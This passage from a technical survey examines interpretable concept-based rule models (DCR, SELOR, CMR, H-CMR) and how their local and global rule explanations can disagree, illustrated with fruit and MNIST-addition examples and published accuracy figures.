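### Joining the local rules into a global one

DCR has no list of rules to inspect, but Barbiero and colleagues propose a way to get a global explanation from it. They run the network on the training data, turn each generated rule into a plain true-or-false rule, and join all the rules for a class by "or":

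banana ⇔ rule for x₁ ∨ rule for x₂ ∨ rule for x₃ ∨ …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the training inputs. This formula can contradict the rules it came from. Suppose the training data contains two bananas. For one of them the network generates *yellow*, and for the other *yellow ∧ ¬round*. Anything that satisfies the longer rule also satisfies the shorter one, so the formula reduces to

banana ⇔ yellow.

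Now the network receives a lemon, which is yellow and round, and generates *yellow ∧ ¬round* for it. The lemon does not satisfy this rule, so DCR correctly classifies it as not a banana, but the global formula classifies it as a banana. Both explanations were correct for the two training bananas, and nothing in the training data revealed the conflict.

The conflict arises because each local rule depends on an unstated condition. *Yellow* was a sufficient test for the first banana only because the network had already selected that test based on the banana's embeddings. Joining the rules with "or" drops this condition and applies every test to every fruit. The global formula can also wrongly reject a fruit. A new green banana might get the rule *soft ∧ ¬round* and satisfy it, but the global formula would reject it because it isn't yellow.

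In Debot and Marra's experiment at τ = 0.1, the rules for the sum 3 include "the first digit is not 7" and "the second digit is not 2". Joined by "or", these two rules alone accept every pair except 7 followed by 2. The global formula would therefore assign the sum 3 to at least 99 of the 100 pairs, even though the network that produced the local rules is right more than nine times out of ten.

Barbiero and colleagues' own global formula for MNIST-addition is far better. They list the rules from 10,000 training examples, with the number of times each occurred, and all but one are correct. The wrong rule, in which 3 and 6 add up to 8, occurred once, while the correct rule, in which they add up to 9, occurred 89 times. Read strictly, the global formula accepts both sums for all 90 of these examples, so one wrong local rule affects 89 inputs for which the network generated a correct one. A reader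 can spot the mistake from its count and delete it, but the formula then no longer covers the example on which the network made it.

Barbiero and colleagues list as one of DCR's main limitations that its global rules may not match the model's exact reasoning, and they call the joined formula an approximation. Debot and colleagues go further and say that DCR's global behaviour cannot be inspected at all, because each rule exists only for a single example.

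The DCR paper reports error rates of 0 to 0.02% for a selection of rules on tasks whose correct rules are known. These rates measure how often a rule's label changes when the rule is converted from fuzzy to true-or-false form, not how often the global formula and the local rules agree. In Gödel logic the two forms should almost always give the same label, because taking a minimum, a maximum or one minus a value gives the same result whether one rounds before or after the step, as long as the cut-off is 0.5 throughout and no value is exactly 0.5. The low rates show that a reader can trust the true-or-false version of a single rule for the input that produced it, but they provide no evidence about how that rule performs on other inputs.

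### Accuracy and stability

DCR is often much more accurate than other readable models. Barbiero and colleagues compared it with decision trees and logistic regression on the concept values, and found that it improved ROC AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) by up to about 25%. The gains were largest on tasks where the embeddings contain information that the concept values lack.

The Dot task has two arrows as its hidden variables, and the model must say whether they point in the same direction. The two concepts state only whether the arrows agree with fixed reference arrows, so two inputs can have identical concept values but different correct answers. Any fixed formula over the concepts gives both inputs the same answer. To get both right, DCR has to use the embeddings, which alone distinguish the inputs, to generate a rule that is true for one and a different rule that is false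 for the other. So DCR gains most over the other readable models on tasks where no global formula over the concepts could match all of its correct predictions.

Barbiero and colleagues tested another use of this flexibility on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They trained the models on three facial attributes and tested them on a set of three, only one of which was also used in training. The other readable models did little better than chance. DCR still generalised well, because φ and ψ work on any concept that has an embedding.

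On MNIST-addition, DCR scored 97.4%. Four systems given the rules of addition in advance scored between 97.2% and 98.0%, so DCR lost little accuracy by learning them. It also had no labels for the individual digits. To stop the network from storing a digit's identity only in its embeddings, Barbiero and colleagues forced the encoder to make crisp choices and added a second predictor that computed the sum from the concept values alone. Afterwards they matched the network's concepts to the ten digits by hand.

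DCR scored lower on the same benchmark in later comparisons, with 90.7% in Debot and colleagues' paper and around 93% to 94% in Debot and Marra's. Debot and Marra attribute the difference to the set-up, because the later experiments round the concept values before evaluating the rule, which prevents leakage. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the original experiment also used crisp concepts. The later experiments also supplied labels for the digits and trained DCR differently, and nobody has tested these differences separately. The original result may still be correct, but it depends on more than the rule generator.

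The other results in Debot and colleagues' comparison are mixed. With the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 missing, DCR still scored 92.2% on MNIST-addition, compared with 72.5% for the concept bottleneck. But it scored lower than an ordinary network on a different CelebA task (35.7% compared with 65.3%) and on restaurant reviews (67.3% compared with 88.7%). A network that can generate any rule for any input can in principle match any classifier, but training does not always find the right rules.

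Barbiero and colleagues also measured how much explanations changed when they perturbed inputs slightly, over a range of perturbation sizes, without changing the prediction. DCR scored 0.000 on three of four datasets, where 0 means no change, and 0.165 on Dot. LIME, a popular method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it, scored between 0.013 and 1.900. Decision trees and logistic regression scored 0 on every dataset because their rules are fixed.

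The result suggests that rules are stable under tiny changes to the input, such as noise in a photograph. On the artificial tasks, however, the high temperature had already put every concept into every rule, so only a change of sign could alter a rule's conditions. A global explanation would also need different images of bananas to get the same rule, which stability around one image does not establish.

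### Testing each rule on the whole dataset

One way to choose among the many rules that fit an input is to check how well each one works on other examples. Lee, Wang and colleagues, in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022), built this test into a system called SELOR. It takes an existing network, such as a language model that classifies reviews, and replaces the last layer with a rule generator. The generator adds one condition at a time, up to four in their experiments, and can only choose conditions that the input satisfies. Since the resulting rule is always true for the input, its truth can't determine the class. SELOR instead estimates what share of the training examples that satisfy the rule belong to each class, and uses that share as the probability of the class.

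Suppose the training data contains 100 yellow fruits, 40 of them bananas. The rule *yellow* then gives "banana" a probability of 0.4. If 42 of the yellow fruits are not round, including all 40 bananas, the rule *yellow ∧ ¬round* gives about 0.95. Nothing in DCR favors either rule for a banana, but SELOR's training favors the second because it rewards a high probability for the correct class.

A rule that fits a single training example would get a perfect score this way, so SELOR corrects for small numbers. The probability is

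(n₁ + β) / (n + Kβ),

where n is the number of examples that satisfy the rule, n₁ is how many of them belong to the class, K is the number of classes and β is a constant that the system learns. With two classes and β = 1, a rule that covers one banana and nothing else gets 2/3, or about 0.67, while *yellow ∧ ¬round* gets 41/44, or about 0.93. Lee and colleagues put the number of possible rules in their experiment at about 6 trillion, far too many to count examples for each. They therefore count them for a sample of rules, 10,000 of each length, and train a second neural network to estimate the counts for the rest.

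SELOR was almost as accurate as the original networks, with an average score of 77.97 across three datasets compared with their 77.98. Nine people then judged explanations for 50 reviews and 50 records from the Adult income dataset. On average, they considered SELOR's explanations reasonable in 94.4% of cases for the reviews and 90.7% for the income data, compared with 89.8% and 42.7% for LIME's. The judges assessed whether an explanation naturally led to the prediction, not whether it revealed why the network had selected that rule.

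A rule can also pass the test on the data without being a good reason for the prediction. Lee and colleagues found that many of the rules for positive reviews contained the word "vegas". When they removed the word from the list of allowed conditions, accuracy on the 169 affected reviews rose slightly, from 89.9% to 90.5%. But one positive review, about eating a slice of pizza and passing out, ended with "Oh Vegas…", and the model classified it correctly only when it could use the word.

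SELOR removes one source of conflict between local and global explanations. The same rule leads to the same class whichever input it came from, so *yellow* could not support "banana" for one fruit while most yellow fruits were something else. The explanations can still conflict when an input satisfies several rules. A review that calls the food tasty and overpriced may satisfy one rule for "positive" and another for "negative", and the neural generator determines which one SELOR uses. Joining all the "positive" rules with "or" would classify the review as positive even if SELOR had classified it as negative.

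The probability attached to each rule gives the reader some warning of this, which DCR does not offer. If a rule has a probability of 0.95, about 5% of the training examples that satisfy it have a different label. Because these labels come from the data rather than the model's outputs, the probability measures how well the rule describes the data and only indirectly indicates how often the model would contradict it.

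Lee and colleagues also say that SELOR does not guarantee similar explanations for similar inputs, because a small change in wording can make a different rule the best one. Most of its rules apply to few inputs. For example, the rule that a review containing "awesome" and "tasty" is positive applies to only 0.37% of the inputs, so a global explanation made from such rules would have to be very long.

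## Networks that choose a rule from a learned list

Debot and colleagues introduced the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) in 2024 to provide the complete list of rules that DCR lacks. During training, CMR learns a short list of rules for each class, called the rulebook, which stays fixed afterward. For each input, a neural network chooses one of these rules, and the model evaluates that rule on the concepts. A user can therefore print every rule before the model classifies any input.

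### How CMR stores, selects and evaluates rules

CMR stores each rule as a rule embedding, a vector of 100 to 1,000 numbers in the experiments. A small neural network decodes the vector into three probabilities for each concept, one for each role it could play. This decoder does not receive the input, so a given vector always produces the same rule. Rounding the role probabilities after training turns the rulebook into an ordinary list of conjunctions.

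The selector is a separate neural network. It receives the input, usually as an embedding, and gives each rule in the rulebook a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The model's output is

p(banana | x) = Σⱼ p(rule j | x) · ∏ᵢ vᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over the rules and the product over the concepts. The product is the probabilistic value of rule j, so vᵢⱼ is cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ or 1, depending on the role of concept i. The output is a weighted average of these values, with weights from the selector.

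Suppose the rulebook for "banana" contains two rules:

1. banana ← yellow ∧ ¬round
2. banana ← soft ∧ ¬round

For the fruit with 0.9 for yellow, 0.2 for round and 0.7 for soft, the value of rule 1 is again 0.72, and that of rule 2 is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the selector weights them 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.56, or about 0.70. If the model rounds the concept values first, as it did in the experiments, both rules are true and the output is 1.

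Training adjusts the encoder, the selector, the rule embeddings and the decoder together. A rule has to be right only for the inputs on which the selector gives it weight, so different rules can specialise in different kinds of banana. The selector can also settle too early on a poor division of the inputs, so Debot and colleagues reset its weights every 10 to 40 passes through the training data, which allows it to start using rules it had neglected.

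### Rules that describe their examples

A correct label leaves the choice of rule as open in CMR as in DCR, since many rules are true for any one banana. CMR narrows the choice with an extra term in training that rewards a rule for resembling the examples it serves. For each concept, the term contributes a factor of 1 if the rule's condition matches the example, 0 if it contradicts the example, and 0.5 if the rule leaves the concept out. For a soft, yellow banana that is not round, the products are:

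| Rule | Product |
|---|---|
| yellow ∧ ¬round ∧ soft | 1 |
| yellow ∧ ¬round | 0.5 |
| yellow | 0.25 |
| the empty rule | 0.125 |

The term therefore favours the most detailed rule that fits. If the same rule must also cover hard bananas, requiring softness gives a factor of 0 for every hard one, so it is better to mark softness "irrelevant". Debot and colleagues call the resulting rules prototypes because each describes what its examples have in common.

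The term works only in combination with the reward for correct labels. If a rule is used for one soft and one hard banana, making softness irrelevant gives 0.5 for each, but so does making softness positive with probability 0.5 and negative with probability 0.5. The reward for correct labels favors the first option, because the second has only a 50% chance of producing a rule that is true for either banana. That reward alone could not distinguish between "positive" and "irrelevant" for a concept that is true in all of a rule's examples.

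The number of examples that share a rule depends on the size of the rulebook, which the user sets. Debot and Marra illustrate this with a car that must stop at a red light, whatever the weather. The concepts are "red light" and "cloudy", and the data contain all four combinations. CMR learns *stop ← red* when the rulebook has room for only one rule. If there is room for two, it learns *stop ← red ∧ cloudy* and *stop ← red ∧ ¬cloudy*, because each of these describes its examples completely.

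Both rulebooks make the car stop in the same situations. Someone who reads the whole two-rule list can see that the weather doesn't matter, but the explanation for why the car stopped this morning is that the light was red and the sky was cloudy. The size of the rulebook thus affects the local explanation even when it doesn't affect the decisions.

A smaller rulebook is not always better. In one experiment on MNIST-addition, Debot and colleagues allowed CMR only nine rules per sum, although the sum 9 needs ten. One rule that CMR learned for the sum 3 covered both 1+2 and 3+0. It treated the four concepts for these digits as irrelevant and required the other sixteen to be false, so it was also true for 1+0 and 3+2. The model could use it safely only because the selector did not apply it to those pairs. When the researchers added correct rules by hand and continued training, CMR in every run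 narrowed its own rules until they were correct too.

Debot and Marra consider the number of rules much easier for people to understand than DCR's temperature, but choosing that number can still require judging the rules. Debot and colleagues chose CMR's rulebook size, its embedding size and the weight of its accuracy reward partly by looking at the resulting rules. Debot and Marra count this practice as a drawback of DCR.

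The prototype term applies only to positive examples. Every rule in the banana rulebook implies "banana", so a rule that described a lemon well would be true for the lemon and misclassify it. To reject the lemon, the selector must pick a rule that is false for it, and any such rule works. It might pick *banana ← soft ∧ ¬round*, even though the lemon is hard and round. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that CMR explains only positive predictions and leave explanations of negative ones to future work.

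In the rulebook for restaurant reviews, several learned rules require the food to be good, bad and unmentioned at the same time. No consistent review satisfies these rules, so the selector can use them to reject anything, but they don't explain the rejection.

### Accuracy

In 2024, Debot and colleagues compared CMR with DCR and with an ordinary neural network (the black box). The figures are averages over three runs. They are percentages of inputs classified correctly, except for the bird species, where the figure is the ROC AUC multiplied by 100, so guessing gives 50.

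| Task | CMR | DCR | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-addition | 97.3 | 90.7 | 83.3 |
| MNIST-addition without the concepts for 0 and 1 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 83.3 |
| Coloured digits, even or odd | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| CelebA, three facial attributes | 63.2 | 35.7 | 65.3 |
| Ten bird species | 60.1 | 50.0 | 64.1 |
| Restaurant reviews | 85.1 | 67.3 | 88.7 |

CMR was more accurate than DCR on every task, by a small margin on the coloured digits and a large one on CelebA. The comparison may understate DCR's accuracy, because DCR used a fixed temperature of 10. CMR scored about two to four points below the black box on each of the last three tasks. Its lead over the black box on MNIST-addition is weak evidence for the value of rules, because the black box trained unreliably there (standard error 8.7 points).

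CMR learned good rules on tasks where the correct rules were known. On MNIST-addition, with up to 20 rules per sum, it found every correct rule in every run. On the coloured digits, it learned one rule for each digit and correctly treated colour as irrelevant. The limit of six rules per class probably helped, since there are only five even and five odd digits. By the same reasoning as in the red-light example, a limit of ten would have allowed a separate rule for each digit in each colour.

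CMR also responded well to corrections. When Debot and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts on MNIST-addition with the true ones, CMR's accuracy rose to 100%, while DCR's rose from 90.7% to 94.1%. In this experiment, unlike the others, CMR's selector received the concept values instead of an embedding of the images, so a correction could change both the choice of rule and the result of applying it.

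### Checking a property before deployment

A fixed rulebook makes it possible to prove that the model will never do certain things. The check treats the selector's choice as unknown and asks whether the property holds for every possible choice. For the two banana rules, let s₁ mean "the selector chooses rule 1" and s₂ "the selector chooses rule 2". Exactly one of these is true, and

banana ⇔ (s₁ ∧ yellow ∧ ¬round) ∨ (s₂ ∧ soft ∧ ¬round).

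To check the property "the model never classifies a round fruit as a banana", we set round to true. Both brackets are then false whichever rule the selector chooses, so the property holds. The property "every banana is yellow" fails the check because rule 2 classifies a soft, green, long fruit as a banana. The check covers both rules, so it can fail even if the selector always chooses rule 1 for green fruit and the model never makes this mistake.

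A program can try every combination of concepts when there are few of them, as Debot and colleagues did. For larger models, they suggest standard tools for verifying logical formulas. DCR cannot be checked in this way.

Debot and colleagues' main example comes from a CelebA model with 12 concepts. They wanted to confirm that it never assigns wavy hair to a bald person (*Bald ⇒ ¬Wavy_Hair*). The rulebook for wavy hair has three rules, two of which require the person not to be bald. The third requires all 12 concepts to be true, including "bald", "blond hair" and "brown hair". They treat this rule as always false because nobody is both bald and blond.

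That assumption is true of people, but the network does not enforce it. The concept encoder predicts each attribute separately, so it could mark all 12 as present, and the third rule would then assign wavy hair to someone marked as bald. This is very unlikely, but a proof should state the assumption unless the rule is removed. The proof also covers only people whom the encoder recognises as bald, and the encoder's average accuracy on CelebA was 86.8% per concept.

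The same rulebook also guarantees that the model never classifies a person as male if it recognises them as bald. Two of its three rules for "male" require the person not to be bald, and the third is again the one that requires all 12 concepts, so the reasoning that Debot and colleagues used for wavy hair applies here too. They do not mention this problem. Anyone who reads the three rules can find it, but the accuracy figure would not have exposed it if few photographs show bald men, because errors on them would then lower accuracy only slightly.

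### What the rulebook leaves to the selector

The rulebook alone shows how the model classifies a combination of concepts only if the rules are all true or all false for it. The model accepts the combination if they are all true and rejects it if they are all false. If some rules are true and others false, the selector determines the class, and nobody can read the selector. Debot and colleagues therefore overstate what the rulebook shows when they write that inspecting it reveals exactly how the model predicts the class from the concepts.

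A fruit can be yellow or green, round or long, and soft or hard, which makes eight combinations. The two banana rules determine the answer for six of them. Under these rules, a round fruit is never a banana, a long fruit that is green and hard is not a banana, and a long fruit that is yellow and soft is one. A long fruit that is yellow and hard, or green and soft, satisfies only one of the rules, so it may or may not be a banana.

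The perfect rulebook for MNIST-addition guarantees that the model never accepts a wrong sum for the digits it has recognised, but the model can still reject the correct one. For the pair 4+5, all four rules for the sum 3 are false, so the model cannot answer "3". For 1+2, only one of the four rules is true, and the model answers "3" only if the selector chooses that rule.

How much a rulebook can leave open is clear from Debot and colleagues' proof that CMR is a universal classifier, meaning that it can in theory match any neural network whatever the concepts are. The proof uses three rules:

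- the empty rule, which is always true
- a rule that requires every concept to be true
- a rule that requires every concept to be false

To accept an input, the selector chooses the empty rule. To reject an input in which at least one concept is false, it chooses the rule that requires them all to be true. If all the concepts are true, it chooses the rule that requires them all to be false. The selector can thus produce either class for any input, and the concepts have no influence on the result unless the selector itself takes them into account. (The paper states the theorem for more than three rules, but a poster by Debot and Marra gives three as enough, in line with the proof.)

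The argument needs only two rules, *banana ← yellow* and *banana ← ¬yellow*. Exactly one of them is true for any fruit, so the selector can accept the fruit by choosing that rule or reject it by choosing the other. Neither rule is trivial on its own, so a reader has to consider them together to notice that they don't constrain the model.

Debot and colleagues acknowledge that with the three rules from the proof, the selector in effect predicts the class itself, and that the model is only as interpretable as its rules. The prototype term is meant to prevent this. With 12 concepts, the empty rule gets a factor of 0.5¹², or about 0.0002, for each positive example it is used for, so training strongly favours rules with a higher factor. Empty rules are still possible, however, and several of the published rulebooks contain them.

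One CelebA model had "five o'clock shadow" as its only concept. For each of its three attributes, it learned the three rules from the proof, which are the empty rule, one that requires the shadow and one that requires its absence. Debot and colleagues agree that these rules are not meaningful, but point out that little else is possible with one concept. They also report that CMR's accuracy on CelebA stayed high however many concepts they removed. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the rules contribute to the predictions.

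The model for restaurant reviews had 12 concepts and still learned an empty rule for both "positive" and "negative", as well as the rules that no consistent review can satisfy. The selector can therefore give either answer to either question for any consistent review, and a formal check cannot rule out any of these answers. One of the rules for "positive" requires the food to be bad and the service not to be good. The selector may use this rule only to reject reviews that do not match it, but the rulebook does not show when the selector chooses it.

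On MNIST-addition without the concepts for 0 and 1, the rulebook contains one rule for the sum 3 and another for the sum 4 with the same conditions. Both require the concept for the digit 3 to be true and the other concepts to be false. The pairs 3+0 and 3+1 have the same values for these concepts, so the selector has to use information from the images to tell them apart.

Debot and colleagues measured the selector's contribution more directly on the restaurant reviews. They trained a decision tree on six concepts, extracted its rules for the positive class, and gave them to CMR as its entire rulebook. CMR was more accurate than the tree, which the researchers attribute to the selector. The same list of rules can apparently classify differently depending on whether a neural selector or the tree's fixed procedure applies it.

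This also limits what a user can achieve by editing the rules. Debot and colleagues suggest that a user could remove a bias by forbidding a concept in the rulebook. For example, a bank could ensure that no rule for approving a loan mentions the applicant's sex. But a selector that receives the whole application could still choose a strict rule for women and a lenient one for men.

### When the selected rule does not determine the class

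Even if a reader knows which rule the selector prefers, that rule may disagree with the prediction. CMR's output is a weighted average over the whole rulebook, while the natural local explanation is the selected rule, the one with the highest weight. Suppose the selector gives three rules the weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and only the first is true for the input. With rounded concepts, the output is

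0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.40.

The output is below 0.5, so the model rejects the input, although the selected rule accepts it. If instead the first rule is false and the other two are true, the output is 0.60, so the model accepts an input that the selected rule rejects.

With rounded concepts, the mismatch can occur only if no rule has more than half of the weight. If a rule with a weight of 0.6 is true, it brings the output above 0.5, and if it is false, the other rules can contribute at most 0.4. Without rounding, a large weight does not rule out the mismatch, because a rule with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.72 contributes only about 0.43.

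A user could avoid the problem by evaluating only the selected rule, but the model would then be a slightly different classifier, and its accuracy might change. The published accuracies of CMR use the weighted average, so they do not show how often the selected rule alone would have given a different answer. The problem does not affect the formal checks, at least for rounded concepts, because the average is 0 when all the rules are false and 1 when all are true, whatever the weights.

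### Measuring reliance on the selector

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a way to measure how much a model depends on a sidechannel, a path for information that bypasses the model's concepts. In CMR the sidechannel is the selector's choice of a rule, and in DCR it is the generated rule. They distinguish two properties that are often both called "interpretable". A model is functionally interpretable if people can follow the step from concepts and sidechannel to class, as they can with a logical rule. Its representations are interpretable only to the extent that the prediction depends on concepts alone. By these definitions, CMR fully meets the first standard but only partly meets the second.

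The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) compares two ways of running the same model. The normal way uses the sidechannel. The other, called bottleneck mode, replaces the sidechannel with something that does not depend on the input, so only the concepts can affect the class. SIS is the share of inputs for which both ways give the same class.

One form of bottleneck mode for CMR applies every rule and accepts the input if any rule is true. Suppose the rulebook contains *banana ← yellow ∧ ¬round* and *banana ← soft*. For a ripe tomato, the selector chooses the first rule and the model correctly rejects it. In bottleneck mode, the model also applies the second rule, which is true, so it accepts the tomato. If 20 of 100 inputs are ripe tomatoes and the other 80 get the same class in both modes, the SIS is 80%.

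The score is an estimate from a sample, and Debot and Marra give a formula for its uncertainty. As an example, they state a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for an SIS of 60% on 1,000 test inputs. But their formula gives a margin of about 4.3 points, so the interval should be roughly 56% to 64%.

In tests of CMR, DCR and three other models on CelebA and MNIST-addition, the models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on MNIST-addition, where the concepts contain everything needed to compute the sum. Adding a penalty during training for differences between the two modes raised the scores but lowered accuracy somewhat. The user can adjust the penalty's weight to decide how much accuracy to give up.

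On MNIST-addition, CMR was either accurate but dependent on its selector or independent of it but inaccurate, depending on the penalty. In principle it could have been both accurate and independent, since the correct rules for each sum, joined by "or", solve the task without a selector. Debot and Marra conclude that CMR's training fails to find such rules. When they supplied rules from decision trees and let CMR learn only three more, it came close to perfect accuracy and a perfect SIS, which shows that the rule format is adequate for the task.

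This seems to contradict the 2024 result, in which CMR found every correct rule in every run. The results probably differ because in 2025 Debot and Marra switched off the prototype term, the part of CMR's training that encourages descriptive rules. They did this so that users' preferences about rule length would not affect the comparison. The 2024 rulebook would probably have scored well, because joining its rules with "or" gives the correct sum whenever the encoder has read both digits correctly.

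The low score of ordinary CMR may partly reflect how bottleneck mode is computed. For models trained without the penalty, Debot and Marra describe replacing the selector's weights with their averages over the training data, which can give even a perfect rulebook a low score. For example, suppose the four correct rules for the sum 3 have average weights of 0.25 each. The pair 1+2 makes one of them true, so the output is 0.25 and bottleneck mode rejects a pair that the normal model accepts. The general finding does not depend on CMR, since the other models also had low scores.

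SIS can be low even when the sidechannel carries no information beyond the concepts. In the 2024 experiment on MNIST-addition, the selector received only the concept values, but because it was a neural network, its choice of rule was as hard to follow as if it had used the images. Debot and Marra argue that a sidechannel is uninterpretable even then, because nobody has trained it to correspond to anything a person would recognise.

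### Rules for the concepts as well as the class

CMR uses rules only to predict the class from the concepts. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) introduces H-CMR, which also uses rules to predict concepts. A neural network predicts only a few source concepts and an embedding from the input. Every other concept has its own rulebook, whose rules refer to other concepts. For example, the model might predict "yellow" and "soft" from an image, derive "ripe" from *ripe ← yellow ∧ soft*, and then use "ripe" to decide whether to recommend eating the fruit.

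Rules of this kind could become circular, with "ripe" defined by "soft" and "soft" by "ripe". H-CMR prevents this by learning an order for the concepts and allowing a rule to use only concepts that come earlier in that order. It also learns which concepts are sources, which are those whose rules are all empty.

The benefit is largest when a person corrects a mistake. Changing "yellow" leaves the other concepts unchanged in CMR, but in H-CMR it can also change "ripe" and everything that depends on "ripe", because the rules for "ripe" include "yellow" and the selector for "ripe" receives it as an input. In experiments on four datasets, such corrections improved predictions of the remaining concepts far more in H-CMR than in models that predict each concept separately. H-CMR's concept accuracy was similar to that of its competitors.

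However, H-CMR has a selector at every step. The paper proves that it is a universal classifier with only two rules per concept, so the selectors can determine the concepts just as CMR's selector can determine the class. H-CMR also computes each derived concept as a weighted average of its rules and rounds it at 0.5 before the next step uses it. If the selected rule for "ripe" is true but has a weight of only 0.40, and the other rules are false, the model treats the fruit as unripe in later steps.

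The list of rules is also less informative about the whole model as the number of steps grows. With ten derived concepts and five rules for each, the selectors could choose any of 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, combinations of rules for one input. The paper claims only "a form of global interpretability" for H-CMR, on the grounds that the memory contains every rule that the model could apply.

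## What it means for two explanations to agree

When a model takes its local and global explanations from one rulebook, as CMR and H-CMR do, every local rule is also in the global list. Agreement is harder to judge when the explanations have separate origins, because the rules can match only partially. For example, one part of a network may generate a rule while another selects one from a rulebook, or an outside method may search for rules that describe a trained model.

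### Four standards of agreement

Take a fruit that is yellow, soft and not round. Suppose the local rule is *banana ← yellow ∧ ¬round* and the global rule is *banana ← yellow*. Whether they agree depends on the standard, and there are at least four, from weak to strong:

- Same class: the rules give the same output for this input.
- Both true: each rule is true of this input.
- Same behaviour: the rules have the same truth value for every input that can occur.
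- Same rule: every concept has the same role in both.

Both rules are true of the fruit, so both give "banana". If the fruit were round, the local rule would reject it and the global rule would still accept it, so they do not have the same behaviour. (This is a difference between the rules. The network itself might use other rules for a rounder fruit.)

Comparing classes is too lax because it ignores the reason for the output. For a hard green lime, *banana ← yellow* and *banana ← soft* both give "not a banana", one because of the colour and the other because of the texture. When a class is rare, two rules for it will almost always agree in this way. On MNIST-addition, take one rule for the sum 3 that is true only for the pair 1+2, and another that is true only for 9+9. The second rule never correctly identifies a sum of 3, yet the two rules agree on 98 of the 100 pairs because both answer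 "no".

Requiring both rules to be true of the input excludes these cases, but many different rules still count as agreeing. With 20 concepts, more than a million rules are true of any one input, and any two of them agree in this sense. For example, the soft yellow banana satisfies both *soft* and *¬round*, which have no concept in common.

*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) uses a notation from logic that makes behaviour easier to compare, representing a condition by the set of inputs that satisfy it. Two conditions behave alike if their sets are equal, and one entails the other if its set lies inside the other's. Of the eight possible fruits, four satisfy the global rule, *yellow*, and two of those also satisfy the local rule, *yellow ∧ ¬round*. The local rule is therefore a stricter version of the global one.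 The rule *soft ∧ ¬round* also differs from the local rule on two fruits, but neither entails the other, because a long, hard, yellow fruit satisfies only the local rule and a long, soft, green fruit satisfies only *soft ∧ ¬round*. Counting the inputs on which two rules differ is therefore not enough to tell whether one entails the other.

Calautti and colleagues study necessary conditions, which every input in a class must meet. If a model required applicants to be male to get a loan, for example, that condition would expose a bias. Suppose a model classifies a fruit as a banana exactly when it is yellow and not round. Then *yellow* is necessary for "banana", and *yellow ∧ ¬round* is sufficient. Both describe the model correctly, although *yellow* also covers round yellow fruits, which the model rejects. A reader should check that both explanations are meant to be sufficient conditions before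 treating a difference between them as a conflict.

### Which inputs can occur

If every combination of concepts can occur, two conjunctions behave alike only if they are the same rule. Suppose one has a condition that the other lacks, such as *¬round*. Then some round fruit satisfies the other rule but not this one. Different rules can behave alike only if no such fruit can exist.

This is the case for many rules on MNIST-addition, such as the short rule "the first digit is 1 and the second digit is 2" and the full rule, which also negates the other 18 digit concepts. Out of about a million combinations of the 20 concepts, the short rule is true for 262,144 and the full rule for only one of these. In the other 262,143, at least one image would have to show two digits at once, so the rules never differ on a valid input. A literal comparison would still count them as a mismatch, because 18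 of the 20 concepts have different roles in the two rules.

Whether a combination is valid depends on the concept encoder as well as on the images. An encoder that predicts each concept separately could give both "1" and "7" a probability above 0.5 for a badly written digit. After rounding, the short rule would accept the image pair and the full rule would reject it. Without rounding, the two rules can differ even when the encoder is right about every concept. If it gives each true concept 0.95 and each false one 0.05, the short rule has a value of 0.95², or about 0.90, and the full rule has a value of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two rules predict different classes.

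### Rules that hold for everyone they cover

Researchers who explain finished models from the outside have studied the related question of whether a rule given to one person also holds for everyone else who satisfies it. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives an example in which a model predicts that a person is likely to default. The explanation is that the model predicts a high risk for all 700 people in the data whose external risk estimate is below 63 and whose revolving debt burden is above 73. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) explains that exceptions to the rule would matter to a lender because a rejected customer could find someone who also satisfied it and still got a loan.

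Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find such rules by solving a minimum set cover problem. They look for the fewest conditions that together exclude every past case that received a different prediction. Suppose we want to explain the soft yellow banana, and the only other fruits on record are a lemon and a ripe tomato. The condition *¬round* excludes both, so the shortest consistent rule is *banana ← ¬round*. If the records also include a cucumber, the rule needs a second condition, such as *yellow*.

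*Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) notes that if the global explanation is a list of rules joined by "or", a consistent rule for one person can be seen as a rule from that list that applies to them. The local explanation then agrees with the global one because it is part of it. The paper adds that such rules can be hard to find.

The cucumber also shows the weakness of checking only past cases. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, call a rule data-consistent if it holds for every case on record, and globally consistent only if it holds for every possible combination of features. To test a rule, they keep its conditions fixed and use a program called GeCo to search for changes to the other features that would reverse the prediction. Any case GeCo finds is a counterexample, and a consistent rule must contain at least one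 condition that excludes it, which their algorithms use to decide which conditions to add.

The two kinds of consistency gave very different results. On the Adult income data, 97.4% of the rules from the set-cover method were not globally consistent, and nor were 87.0% of the rules from Anchor, a popular method that requires a rule to hold only with high probability. Geng and colleagues also tested classifiers that were themselves rules with six conditions, so the correct explanation was known. On these, only 1.3% of the set-cover rules and 7.8% of Anchor's were consistent, while their own two counterfactual-based algorithms found the exact rule every time. On real data, the greedier of these two algorithms had no failures on two datasets, but 1% of its rules failed on FICO's credit data and 23% on Yelp reviews, although Geng and colleagues state in their introduction that it generates only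 consistent rules.

The 97.4% figure probably overstates the problem for customers. Rudin and Shaposhnik claim consistency only with the model's predictions on past data, and some of GeCo's counterexamples may describe people who could not exist. As with the digits, the answer depends on which combinations of feature values count, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that representing realistic dependencies between features is an open problem. The test can also understate the problem, since GeCo may miss a counterexample that exists.

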